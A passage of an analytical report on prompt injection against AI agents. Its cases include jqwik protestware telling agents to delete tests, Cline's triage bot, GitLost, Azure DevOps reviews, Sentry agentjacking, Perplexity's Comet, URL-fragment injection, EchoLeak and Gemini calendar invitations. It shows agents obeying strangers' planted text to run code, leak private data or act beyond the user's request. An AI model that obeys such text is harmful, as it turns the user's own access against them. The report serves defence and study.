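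The trusted channel was the project's ordinary documentation and an error message that pointed to the next step. Hall and Engelbrecht emphasise that the harmful command was never in the repository, so "no scanner would ever catch it, no human reviewer would ever see it". This is true of the command, but the repository did contain a script that downloaded something and ran it without showing it. An experienced reviewer who opened the script would have wanted to know what it was downloading, and a scanner could look for scripts that do this.

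Whether this was a prompt injection is also debatable. The developer had asked for a working installation, and the agent followed the steps listed as necessary in the documentation. A person following the same notes by hand would have lost control of the machine in the same way. In that sense the repository was malicious software, which people were being tricked into running long before language models existed.

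On the other hand, the developer had authorised the agent to install a program, but certainly not to give someone else control of the computer. The agent also made it less likely that someone would notice the problem. A person who installs software by hand can read the script first, and some people do. Here the agent went straight from the error to the fix without examining what the fix would do.

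The demonstration shows that the attack is possible but gives no success rate. Hall and Engelbrecht report no change to Claude Code in response. They want agents to show the user everything a setup command will run, including the scripts it starts and whatever those scripts download. They also advise developers to treat an unfamiliar project's setup instructions as untrusted code, a precaution that predates AI.

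### A maintainer and his users' agents

In the cases so far, an outsider, real or imagined, wrote the hostile text. The case of jqwik, a Java testing library, is harder because the library's own developer, Johannes Link, wrote the text. On 25 May 2026 he released version 1.10.0 with a line telling AI agents to delete the jqwik tests and code in the project they were working on. Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026) explains that people watching the tests run in a terminal would not see the line, but software that captured the raw output could read it in full. Coding agents capture that output because they run tests and read the results to check whether their changes work.

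Link was protesting the use of AI to write software. Snyk, a company that sells security tools, points out that nobody had stolen a password or broken into anything. The release came from the right person through Maven Central, the public store where Java projects get their libraries, so the text would have passed any check of where it came from.

Link did not have the authority to give this instruction. People who use a library run its author's code, but that does not put the author in charge of their projects. Link had a great deal of authority over jqwik itself, and could write what he liked in it, stop maintaining it, or refuse contributions written with AI. If he had put a request to delete some old tests in an instruction file in jqwik's own repository, an agent working on jqwik should have taken it seriously. But he aimed the line in version 1.10.0 at agents in other people's projects,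 and the tests he asked them to delete belonged to those people.

Nakibly and Babo reach the same answer by asking who the victim is. They count hidden text as an attack if it is meant to turn someone else's agent against the person it works for, whoever wrote it. By this test, a maintainer who hides an instruction for his users' agents is attacking his users, but an owner can plant one in his own repository to test his own agents without attacking anyone. The definition suits repositories well because the same sentence can be normal configuration in one place and sabotage in another. It works less well for harmless instructions. A maintainer who quietly had his users' agents add a friendly mention of jqwik to their documentation would hardly be acting against their interests, but he would still be directing agents that aren't his.

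Link may not have owed his users a working library, but that doesn't justify deliberately causing them a loss. A defender could argue that free software comes with no promises, and that developers who let an agent work on their code unwatched have accepted the risk. But the absence of a warranty wouldn't justify hiding ordinary code that deleted the same files. Link also couldn't know whom he would harm. The instruction would have worked just as well against a careful programmer who used an agent only to run the tests.

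An agent might well have ignored the line anyway. Ars Technica's *Fed up with vibe coders, dev sneaks data-nuking prompt injection* (2026) reproduces the order, which is so blunt and so unlike normal test output that it resembles the textbook examples models learn to resist. The installation steps in the README study were much closer to what the user had asked for.

### Attacks that don't need to deceive the model

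Some flaws in coding agents don't depend on how the model interprets text, though reports often group them with prompt injection. The firm AIR Security disclosed one, called Plugin4Shell, in September 2026. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) summarises the flaw, which affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI, and let an attacker run code on a user's machine without the user clicking on anything.

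The flaw was in how the four agents handled plugins, packages that add abilities to an agent. A plugin marketplace can tie its listing to one exact version of the plugin's code, identified by a long number called a hash, so that users get the version somebody reviewed. The agents requested the right hash but never checked that the code they received matched it, so an attacker could supply different code under the reviewed version's hash.

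The damage could be as bad as in the 0DIN demonstration, and in both cases somebody relied on a review that did not cover the code that ran. But nobody had to persuade a model with text, so a model that perfectly distinguished its user's instructions from a stranger's would have been just as exposed. The remedy is also different, because the agent's software can compare the code with the hash and refuse to continue if they don't match, regardless of how a README is worded.

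## Issues, pull requests and error reports: strangers' text in automated work

An agent's software can check a plugin against its hash, but it can't check a bug report that way, because bug reports are meant to let people outside a project describe problems in their own words. GitHub calls these reports issues, and on most public projects anyone with an account can open one.

### Why projects let an agent answer first

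Someone has to read each issue, decide whether the bug is real, look for duplicates and pass it to the right person. Programmers call this triage, and on a popular project it takes a lot of time. If the gardener's planting calendar caught on, she might find thirty new issues one morning, half of them about the same frost date. An agent could read each one, check it against the code, label duplicates and ask for missing details. GitHub Actions, the site's service for running automated jobs called workflows, can start such an agent whenever somebody opens an issue.

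The arrangement saves the most time when nobody has to approve each run. *GitInject* (2026), a study of attacks on agents in these workflows, reports that the agents read pull request descriptions from outside contributors, issues from anonymous users, comments in other people's code, and web pages. The agents also inherit the workflow's privileges. They hold a token for the repository, which works like a password, and they can run commands and post comments that every contributor sees. In some projects they can also start further workflows. The study uses Willison's phrase "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out.

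So anyone can write the text, while very few people hold the credentials. On the gardener's project, only she would.

### Cline's triage agent

Cline is an open-source coding assistant whose makers had announced five million installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow that ran Claude on every new issue. Any GitHub user could trigger the workflow, which pasted the issue's title into Claude's prompt and let Claude run commands. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) showed that a stranger could therefore use the title to make Claude run code of their choosing. The attack worked every time he tested it on his own copy of the repository.

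The maintainers had limited the workflow's GitHub access to reading the repository and writing on issues, so it could not change Cline's code. However, it shared a cache with the workflow that published a test version of Cline every night. GitHub keeps files in this cache so that later jobs run faster. Code running in the triage job could leave altered files there, and the nightly job would load those files. The nightly job held Cline's publishing credentials, which also worked for ordinary releases, so an issue title could, in principle, affect everyone who updated Cline.

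Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026. He tried again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, but received only a ticket number. On 9 February he published his findings, and Cline removed the workflow within half an hour.

Cline then began replacing its credentials. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the maintainers deleted the wrong token for npm, the public store from which developers install JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one working. The management page they checked showed no active tokens. On 10 February an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they had working credentials for npm and a second store. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked everything.

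At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. It was identical to the previous version except for an added script that installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 and, according to GitLab's advisory *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), marked the bad one as deprecated at 11:30, after it had been available for about eight hours.

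The security firm StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads in that time (Likhith, 2026, *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*). Socket, another security firm, put the package's usual traffic at around 90,000 downloads a week, or roughly 4,300 every eight hours. So the release probably spread only through people and automated systems installing Cline as usual. The number of people affected may be well below 4,000, since build systems download packages too.

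Likhith considers OpenClaw dangerous to find on a machine because it can run commands, read stored passwords and keep working in the background after a restart. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), rates the impact as low because the release did not install or start the background service. Plate's assessment fits the script better, since the script only installed the package. But the same script could have installed a password stealer. Although the result was mild, this was still exploitation, because the users had not agreed to take part in a test.

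StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release within 14 minutes. The release came from an ordinary account and had no signed record of how it was built. Earlier versions had come from Cline's automated pipeline on GitHub with such a record. The release still stayed up for most of the working morning in California.

Cline concluded that its old arrangement was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning the ability to run commands. It has since abandoned AI triage. Any future automation will have read-only access and be unable to run commands, and the workflows that hold publishing credentials no longer use the shared cache. Publishing to npm now relies on short-lived credentials tied to a single workflow run, so there is no permanent token to steal. Staff must also test that revoked credentials no longer work. None of these measures depends on a model recognizing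 a malicious title.

### How the token was stolen

Nobody disputes that the flaw existed from 21 December to 9 February, or that the publisher of version 2.3.0 used a genuine Cline token. It is less clear how that person got the token.

In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) describes searching a public archive of GitHub activity with a security tool built on Claude Code. He recovered a deleted issue from 28 January, twelve days before Khan went public. An unknown account had opened it twelve minutes after copying Cline's repository, and its title followed the wording of Khan's tests. Khan confirmed that his test copy had been public until recently, and Bargury infers that the account's owner found the wording there. If so, the attacker got the idea from Khan's testing rather than from his blog post.

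A day earlier, the same account had attacked a test repository belonging to the software company New Relic. The hostile text was the name of a branch (a separate line of work within a project), and an ordinary script ran it as a command, with no language model involved. Strangers' text was already a hazard in automated work before agents were in use. Programmers can fix a script like that much as they fix SQL injection.

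Between 31 January and 3 February, starting three days after the issue, Cline's nightly release jobs failed in an unusual way that Khan recognised as a sign of cache tampering. He calls the triage workflow "the most obvious path" for the intruder but says it is unclear whether the attack began there.

Bargury could not recover the code that the issue would have made Claude run, because the account had deleted it. Cline's post-mortem explains what an attacker could have done but does not say how this attacker took the token. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) states that the exact method "has not been publicly confirmed".

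The publisher's identity is also uncertain. Bargury attributes both the issue and the release to the same account with "HIGH confidence". Yet the *Claude Code transcript* (2026), a working file from his investigation dated the day before, lists as an open question whether that account published the release or someone else had obtained the stolen tokens. His finished article contains no evidence that would settle the question.

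Other accounts vary in caution. Khan writes that the publisher was "presumably" the person who exploited the flaw, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) uses "reportedly". Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) and The Hacker News both state as fact that the unknown actor exploited the same flaw.

The inference is still strong. Someone aimed an attack at the right workflow, the right cache showed signs of tampering within days, and two weeks later someone used exactly the kind of credential this route would have yielded. A token leaked from a maintainer's laptop would explain the release but not the earlier attack or the signs of tampering. In the Cline case, prompt injection therefore probably led to software reaching thousands of machines without their owners' consent. Even if it did, the injection alone was not enough. The triage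 agent had been gone for eight days when the release went out, and deleting the right token would have prevented it.

### Review agents from three vendors

Cline's maintainers had themselves chosen poor permissions for their workflow. In April 2026 Aonan Guan, working with researchers at Johns Hopkins University, disclosed a similar weakness in agents that vendors supply ready-made: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. An outsider could open a pull request or comment on an issue, and the agent would read the outsider's text while its workflow held secret keys. That text could lead the agent to reveal the keys where the outsider could see them.

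All three companies paid Guan a bounty, but none had published a security advisory by the time he disclosed the finding. Many projects keep their workflows on one version of a tool. Without an advisory, their maintainers may never learn that they should update, even if the vendor has fixed the newest version.

### The confused deputy

David C called language models confusable deputies, drawing on a problem that PolicyLayer's *Confused Deputy* traces to the programmer Norm Hardy in 1988. Hardy's example was a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to the directory where its operators kept usage statistics and billing records. A user who had no right to change the billing file named it as the destination for some output, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the bills.

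The compiler used a permission from its operators to carry out its user's request, without checking whether the user could have done the same thing directly.

Hardy's user was a legitimate customer of the compiler who chose a file they shouldn't have. A stranger who opens an issue is entitled only to have someone consider the report. An agent that obeys the issue uses its permissions for someone who lacks them, and also mistakes that person for its customer.

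Cline's case involved two deputies, Claude and a nightly job. Claude could run commands and, if the usual reconstruction is right, ran them for a stranger. The nightly job then loaded altered files from the cache and exposed the credentials. Only Claude had to misread any text for the attack to work. A better model might have refused to follow the instructions in the issue title, but the nightly job would have been just as vulnerable to anyone who reached the cache another way.

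### GitLost: private code in a public reply

GitHub's Agentic Workflows, launched in 2026, let a project describe a task in plain language and have an agent carry it out automatically. In July 2026 the security firm Noma disclosed GitLost, its name for an attack on the feature. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) reports that the workflow involved started when someone assigned an issue to a person. The workflow then read the issue's title and text and posted a reply. It also had read access to the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

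An outsider's issue in a public repository could make the agent fetch the contents of a private one and paste them into its public reply. The attacker needs a GitHub account to open an issue, so some reports slightly overstate the case when they describe the attacker as having no credentials. Normally, the project's own members or their automation also decide whether to assign the issue. Neither requirement is much of an obstacle on a project that routinely assigns every new issue.

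The leak required the agent to have both read access across the organisation and the ability to reply in public. Both are ordinary permissions. Read access is useful because an agent answering a question about one program may need to look at a library kept in another repository. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes an earlier case, from May 2025, in which Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner exploited the same combination by using a public issue to make a developer's agent disclose private information.

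Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blames the configuration, while SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) describes a critical vulnerability in GitHub's feature. Blaming the configuration is fair, because an organisation that had limited the agent to one repository would have been safe from this leak. But The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that the flaw had no code fix and that GitHub had not yet documented the risk, and customers can hardly be expected to avoid a combination of settings that the documentation doesn't warn them about. GitHub later updated its documentation, according to Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* (2026), though Noma maintains that the underlying design flaw remains.

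Kiteworks also argues that the agent "never did anything it wasn't authorized to do". That is true of its permissions, since the organisation had allowed it to read private code and post comments. But nobody with authority over the code had decided to publish it. The system checked whether the agent was permitted to take each action, but could not check on whose behalf it was acting.

### Azure DevOps: borrowing a reviewer's access

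Azure DevOps is Microsoft's service for hosting code and managing software projects. Coding agents can connect to it through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside tools. *Invisible Ink* (2026) reports that on 21 July 2026 the firm Manifold Security published an attack on this connection.

*Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes an attack that requires access to one project in the organisation, as a contractor or junior colleague might have. The attacker opens a pull request whose description contains an instruction that the website does not display. The reviewer's AI agent reads the instruction while working with the reviewer's permissions, which may cover many other projects.

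In Manifold's demonstration, a reviewer asked an agent to look over the pull request. The agent used a pipeline (a set of automated jobs) in a project that the attacker could not open. It retrieved confidential pages from that project's wiki and posted them as a comment on the pull request. In the service's logs, all of this would look like the reviewer's activity. The case is close to Hardy's original, with the reviewer's access in place of the compiler's.

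The reviewer had to start the agent, whereas in Cline's case no maintainer did. But this gave little protection, because the reviewer had asked only for an opinion on some code and couldn't see the instruction in the ordinary view. If a company starts such reviews automatically, it loses even that protection.

Microsoft already had a partial defence called spotlighting, which marks outside content so that a model can more easily recognise it as data. The server applied it to text from pipelines and wikis but not to pull request descriptions. Leaving one kind of text unmarked looks very much like an ordinary software mistake that Microsoft could correct, although Underhill writes that the attack exploits trust rather than a software vulnerability. The researchers caution that spotlighting makes attacks harder but does not rule them out. Microsoft acknowledged the report, but Underhill mentions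 no completed fix.

### Agentjacking: error reports anyone can send

In the cases so far, a person would at least recognise that someone else wrote the text. An error report looks like machine output, so a developer has less reason to wonder who wrote it.

Sentry is a service that collects error reports. When a web page crashes in a visitor's browser, the page sends Sentry a description of what went wrong, and the developers read it later. The page must contain a key for submitting reports, which any visitor can find in the page's code. Sentry intends the key to be public. It lets its holder send reports but not read them, and for years the main risk was that somebody would fill a company's list with junk reports.

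The risk grew once developers began asking agents to fetch their unresolved errors and fix them. In June 2026 the security firm Tenet described an attack it called agentjacking, in which a fake error report contains text that looks like Sentry's own advice on fixing the error. The agent follows the advice and runs the attacker's code on the developer's machine. The code runs with the developer's permissions, which usually include access to source code and stored passwords. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that agents ran the code even when they had instructions to ignore such text.

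Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) counts 2,388 exposed organisations. Because the keys are public by design, this figure mainly measures how many organisations a stranger could send a report to, and some of them may never let an agent read one. According to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* (2026), Tenet got its test code to run through AI assistants at over 100 companies, one of them a technology firm in the Fortune 100. The two figures don't give a success rate, because Tenet may not have tested the same organisations it counted as exposed. But the result does show that agents in real companies act on text of this kind. Unless those companies had agreed beforehand, the test also went further than a demonstration on the researchers' own machines.

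Tenet reported the weakness to Sentry on 3 June, and Sentry added a content filter. SC Media describes a broader fix as difficult, since the weakness lies in agents that treat untrusted output as commands. Sentry can't easily solve that, because it has to accept reports from unknown browsers, and a genuine error message can contain almost anything, including commands. The makers of coding agents are better placed to act, for instance by having the agent ask for approval before it runs a command it found in an error report.

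In a passage quoted by Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, Tenet blames "implicit trust" and adds that an agent, unlike a developer, cannot verify whether a report came from a real crash. But a developer cannot tell that from the report alone either. A careful developer would look for the fault in the code before running an unfamiliar command, and an agent with access to the same code could do that too. If the agent did not find the reported fault, it would have good reason not to run the recommended command.

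## Web pages, emails and calendar invitations read for the user

Assistants built into browsers and office software have wider access than a programmer's agent, which usually works on one project at a time. They can read the web pages, emails and calendar entries that their user can read, and many can also act in any account where the user is logged in.

### Why the browser's old protection no longer helps

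Ordinary mail programs and browsers display content and leave the user to decide what to do about it. Browsers also enforce a rule called the same-origin policy, which stops code from one website from reading another site's data. If someone is logged in to a bank, a mailbox and a gardening forum in three tabs, code from the forum can't read the other two.

The same-origin policy restricts websites but not the user, who can copy a number from an email into a forum without the browser blocking it. A browser assistant has the same freedom because it opens pages and fills in forms as the user. If a forum post can direct the assistant, the post's author can reach the user's mailbox without any code from the forum accessing it.

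In *Agentic Browser Security*, a 2025 post for the browser maker Brave, Chaikin and Sahib call the policy "effectively useless" against such an attack. The policy still stops the forum's code, but its designers never meant it to judge why a user goes from one site to another. In *Your AI Browser Could Be Hijacked by a Simple Hidden Message*, Constantinescu (2025) also traces the problem to the agent's use of the user's session, which lets an attack spread beyond the site where it started.

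### Comet and a comment on Reddit

Comet is a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, with an assistant that can click, type and move between sites. In a demonstration by Brave, which was developing a similar assistant, a user opened a Reddit discussion and asked Comet to summarise it. One comment contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it. The assistant followed them. It collected the user's email address, read a one-time login code for their Perplexity account in their Gmail, and posted both in reply to the comment. The commenter could then have taken over the account.

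Comet treated a Reddit comment as trusted input, although any user could have written it and nobody had hacked the site. One-time codes are useful because only the owner of a mailbox should be able to read them, but Comet could read this one because the owner was logged in. Summarising the discussion didn't require access to Gmail, and Chaikin and Sahib reasonably ask why a browser should be able to open a person's email when the person has only asked about a Reddit thread.

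Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it two days later and made a first fix, which Brave found incomplete the next day. By 13 August the flaw appeared to be gone, and Brave published its findings on 20 August. After further testing, Brave found that Perplexity had still not fully dealt with this kind of attack and reported it again. Brave did not mention any victims in its account.

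Brave competes with Perplexity, and its post also promotes the care it takes over its own assistant, so its remarks about the industry should be read with some caution. Perplexity did not dispute the flaw, however, and Brave's researchers later found similar problems elsewhere. *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a later note on this work, describes the whole industry as at severe risk and says that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas. When Brave published more findings in October 2025, Willison could not tell from its post whether the vendors had fixed the problems. He wrote that the ease of such demonstrations was part of why he remained "deeply skeptical" of browser agents as a category.

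### Text in a web address

Simonovich (2025), writing in *Cato CTRL Threat Research* for the security company Cato Networks, described an attack that leaves the website with nothing to delete, unlike a hostile comment on Reddit, which the site could at least remove.

A web address can end in a fragment, the part after a # sign, which usually tells the browser which section of a page to show. The browser does not send the fragment to the website, so it never appears in the site's records. Simonovich found that three browsers passed the whole address, including the fragment, to their AI assistants. A stranger could therefore add text to a link to a bank's real website. If someone followed the link and asked the assistant a question, the model would receive the stranger's text along with the bank's page.

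This input is unexpected because web developers have used URL fragments for decades, and a bank that checked every word on its site would not find the text.

The effects depended on what each assistant could do. Simonovich tested Comet, Microsoft's Copilot in the Edge browser and Google's Gemini in Chrome on demonstration sites. All three could give false information, such as invented market news or a changed medicine dose. Edge asked for confirmation before opening a link that the assistant had supplied, and Chrome often turned such links into Google searches. Only Comet sent the user's details to an outside address in the background, while the user thought they were asking about a loan. The same attack failed against Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and against Atlas.

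Perplexity received the report on 30 July 2025. The bug bounty service that handled it closed the case in August because it saw no security impact. Perplexity acknowledged in October that the case had gone wrong, rated it at the highest severity and completed its fix on 18 November. Microsoft reported a fix on 27 October. Google rated the report low severity and marked it "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)", and the behaviour was unchanged when Simonovich published on 25 November.

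Google's position has some merit. Gemini in Chrome could not act by itself in these tests, and the victim first had to follow a stranger's link, which could just as easily have led to a fake bank. But people learn to spot fake banks by checking the site's name in the address, and in this attack the name is correct. Wrong advice about a dose can also hurt someone without the assistant clicking on anything. An assistant might usefully read the fragment to see which section its user is looking at, but it has no reason to follow instructions there. Google could have let Gemini keep reading the fragment and still treated obeying it as a fault.

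### EchoLeak: an email that nobody opened

Comet's user had chosen the page it read, but office assistants also read material that their users have not selected and may not know they have.

Microsoft 365 Copilot uses a company's own emails and documents to answer employees' questions. It searches this material for relevant passages and adds them to the model's context, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. The employee may not know which passages went into the answer. The material also includes emails from strangers. If one seems relevant to a later question, the search can retrieve it even though the employee never opened it and is working on something else.

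Researchers at Aim Labs showed that such an email could make Copilot disclose private data, and called the flaw EchoLeak. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the flaw exposed anything in Copilot's context and did not depend on any specific user behaviour, which is why press reports call it a "zero-click" attack. The victim still had to use Copilot, but people at a company that has bought it would do that in their ordinary work.

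Microsoft had prepared for such attacks, but Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak* how this one got around several defences in turn, including a classifier meant to detect injected prompts and a filter for links. Willison (2025) recognised the lethal trifecta here too, since Copilot could access private data, read text from outsiders and send data out. Aim Labs called EchoLeak the first zero-click AI vulnerability, but Willison described it as an extended variant of attacks he had already seen in a dozen products.

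EchoLeak is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. In the copy kept by GCVE (2025), Microsoft scores its severity at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gives it 7.5 (high). Both scores assume that the attack is equally easy to carry out, requiring no account and no help from the victim, and that the loss of confidentiality would be high. Microsoft's score is higher mainly because it judged that the damage could reach beyond the faulty component.

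Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May. Information Security Buzz reported that Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The details became public on 11 June.

Nobody is known to have exploited EchoLeak. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded "Exploitation: none" on 14 June, only three days after publication, and Microsoft said that attackers had not accessed users' data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Outsiders largely have to rely on Microsoft's statement, because the service ran on its machines and it holds the records. Still, no victim has come forward, and the flaw was fixed before most people could have heard of it.

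### Calendar invitations and Gemini

Anyone who knows a person's address can also send them a calendar invitation. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) put instructions in invitations, emails and shared documents, then asked Google's Gemini assistants ordinary questions about the user's schedule, mail or files. To answer, Gemini fetched the items containing the attacker's text.

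In the researchers' 14 scenarios, Gemini opened the windows of a flat and turned on the boiler. It also deleted appointments, passed on the contents of emails, revealed the user's location and started a video call that filmed the user. Several of these effects required Gemini to launch other apps on the phone, so the damage extended beyond Google's own services. The researchers ran every test on their own accounts.

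The researchers rated 73 per cent of the threats they analysed as "High-Critical", using a method they adapted from a security standard for cars. The method combines the harm a threat could do with its likelihood. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, which cover the equipment, skill, prior knowledge and preparation time an attack needs, how often the opportunity arises, and how much the victim has to do. The 73 per cent figure does not measure how often such attacks succeed.

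An attack that needs only a laptop, little skill and less than a day's preparation, and is possible at any time, scores 3 on each of those four factors. If the attacker must also know the victim's email address, and the victim must ask a routine question, the attack scores 2 on each of those two factors. The average is 16 divided by 6, or about 2.7, and under this method anything from 2.4 upwards is "very likely". Turning on a stranger's boiler counts as moderate harm, so at that likelihood the risk is high. Opening a window counts as severe harm because a burglar could climb in, so the risk is very high.

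The six criteria don't measure whether anyone wants to carry out such an attack or has ever tried, so "very likely" means something closer to "very easy". Showing this was still useful in 2025, because the researchers were arguing against a common belief that attacks on AI products required specialists and expensive hardware, and anyone who could send an invitation could have carried out theirs.

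Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025. In a statement dated 26 June, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working on its products. It still treated them as a high priority. It added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and better detection of injected prompts, and said that these had reached all users before the findings became public. The researchers lowered their estimate of the risk to between very low and medium to account for defences of this kind. In the paper's summary of its statement, Google mentions no attacks other than the researchers' own.

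### Fraud addressed to two readers

EchoLeak and the calendar attacks were demonstrations, but by then criminals had begun putting text meant for AI systems into real emails. *Threat Spotlight* (2025), from the email security vendor Barracuda, reported malicious prompts hidden in harmless-looking messages in July 2025. That September, a fake Booking.com invoice carried hidden text instructing any language model that checked it to classify it as benign, according to SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*.

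The fake invoice was meant to get past a security filter, which was the usual aim until well into 2026. In *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, written in June for the email security firm Sublime Security, Scholten and Filar (2026) said that almost all the prompt injection they were seeing in real attacks was meant to mislead security tools. A researcher who had seen phishers try to fool such tools with innocuous text hidden from readers told IT Brew, "We did not see it work". In September, Microsoft (2026) described a large phishing campaign that used invisible characters, familiar from prompt injection research, for a purpose other than instructing a model.

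Vendors' terms can obscure whether an attack targets a filter or an assistant. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* uses "direct" injection for an email that tries to make an agent act, and "indirect" for one that tries to fool a filter. Both are indirect in the usual sense, because the text arrives in an email that the system reads while working.

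In the autumn of 2026, two companies described emails aimed at the recipient's AI assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises Barracuda's report of 7 October. One email looked like internal correspondence and carried a locked attachment, with the password in the text, to tempt the reader to open it. If the reader ignored it, hidden text could still lead an assistant to present the message as legitimate or urgent. Another email, an invoice, was written to make the assistant list a change to a supplier's payment details as a priority. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

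*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an example that Sublime Security saw on 22 October. Emails carrying invoices for about $88,000 in the name of a cybersecurity company went mostly to financial controllers. They appeared to come from the recipient's own chief executive or a co-founder, included an invented earlier conversation, and offered a discount that was about to expire. Besides these details, which were meant for the human reader, the emails contained hidden instructions for any email agent to forward the message and its invoice to an address that looked like the company's accounts department. If an agent had done so, the invoice could have arrived from a colleague's account, making it more convincing than one from outside.

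None of these accounts describes an assistant following the hidden instructions or a payment being made as a result. Sublime tried the invoice email on several models. Some did not mention the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some identified the attack and advised the user to report it. Trent lists no model that forwarded the email. The models that did not mention the text may never have received it, since a mail system may remove hidden text before passing an email to the model.

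It would be hard for anyone to know whether an assistant had followed the hidden instructions. Barracuda and Sublime examine mail as it arrives, and usually can't see what a customer's assistant does with it later. A controller who paid a false invoice might never learn that the assistant had described it as urgent in a summary. The presence of hidden text also doesn't show that criminals have found it effective, because adding a paragraph to an email they were already sending takes almost no effort.

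Ordinary invoice fraud is currently a much larger problem. *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) reports a campaign of more than a million emails in early August. These emails also impersonated executives, included invented conversations and asked for nearly $50,000. They targeted people rather than AI systems, though AI probably helped to write them.

The October invoice emails would have had little effect if the assistant had been unable to forward mail. Ben Gibney, quoted by ReversingLabs, calls a summariser that is allowed to send emails or approve requests "a much higher-severity target".

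### What a request for a summary permits

Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, describes a person who sees a suspicious email, sensibly ignores it and later asks an assistant to summarise the inbox. The assistant, which the person trusts, then presents the email as an urgent recommendation. The person asked the assistant to read the inbox, which raises the question of how much of what followed they had agreed to.

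Suppose the gardener asks her assistant what email came in overnight, and a seed merchant has asked her to confirm an order by Thursday. The summary should include the request and make clear that it comes from the merchant. If the assistant confirmed the order, it would be treating the merchant's request as an instruction, although she had only wanted to hear about her mail. That would be a prompt injection even though the merchant meant no harm and was writing to her, not to a machine. A request for a summary lets the emails determine what the summary contains, but it doesn't authorize the assistant to do what the senders ask.

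Urgency is harder to handle because, if the gardener asks which messages are urgent, the assistant has to give some weight to what senders claim. If a stranger falsely writes "urgent" in plain type, the assistant may believe the lie and rank the message too high. Barracuda's attackers wanted the assistant to present their judgement as its own, which a request for a summary never authorizes. Both can produce the same misleading line, and a summary that says who called the matter urgent gives the reader some protection against either.

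A broader request gives the emails more influence. If the gardener says "deal with the routine ones", the assistant may confirm the order, using the seeds and quantities listed in the merchant's email. If she asks it to accept her invitations, an invitation may determine where she will be on Tuesday afternoon, but it should not lead the assistant to open her windows. Her request sets the kind of action, and the message only fills in the details. Even an assistant whose job is to pay invoices should therefore not treat an invoice as authorisation to pay it.

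When the gardener lets her assistant send mail, she doesn't give any of that permission to the people who write to her. People who connect an assistant to their mailbox know that strangers can write to it, and they may accept some risk of mistakes. The argument that users have accepted the risk is weakest for EchoLeak, where an employee might have asked about a budget without mentioning email, and so agreed at most to a search of the company's files.

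Users can also give a particular sender authority. A controller might tell an assistant to do whatever the chief executive asks by email. Some of the October emails appeared to come from the chief executive, so that assistant would have had to find out who really wrote them before it could rely on the controller's permission.

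## Extensions and plugins: mistaking who is speaking

An application can label an email as outside content, whoever wrote it, and a well-trained model can decline to follow instructions in it. But a browser extension can sometimes send text to the model through the channel reserved for the user's own requests, and that text is then mislabeled as coming from the user.

Extensions are small programs that people add to a browser, for example to block adverts or correct spelling. Many can read and change the pages their users visit. Some AI assistants are extensions too, including Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, which works in a panel beside the page.

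Suppose the gardener's assistant reads a web page containing a request to send her customer list to a stranger. A good model would ignore the request. But if the model receives the same request as a message typed by her, it should probably comply, because she may send her list to anyone she likes. Training the model to ignore every instruction in web pages wouldn't help in the second case, because the application has already labelled the request as hers.

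Security engineers call the missing step sender authentication, which means confirming who sent a message before acting on it. Ordinary code can often do this reliably. For instance, when a website sends a message to a browser extension, the browser identifies the site to the extension.

### ShadowPrompt: too many trusted senders

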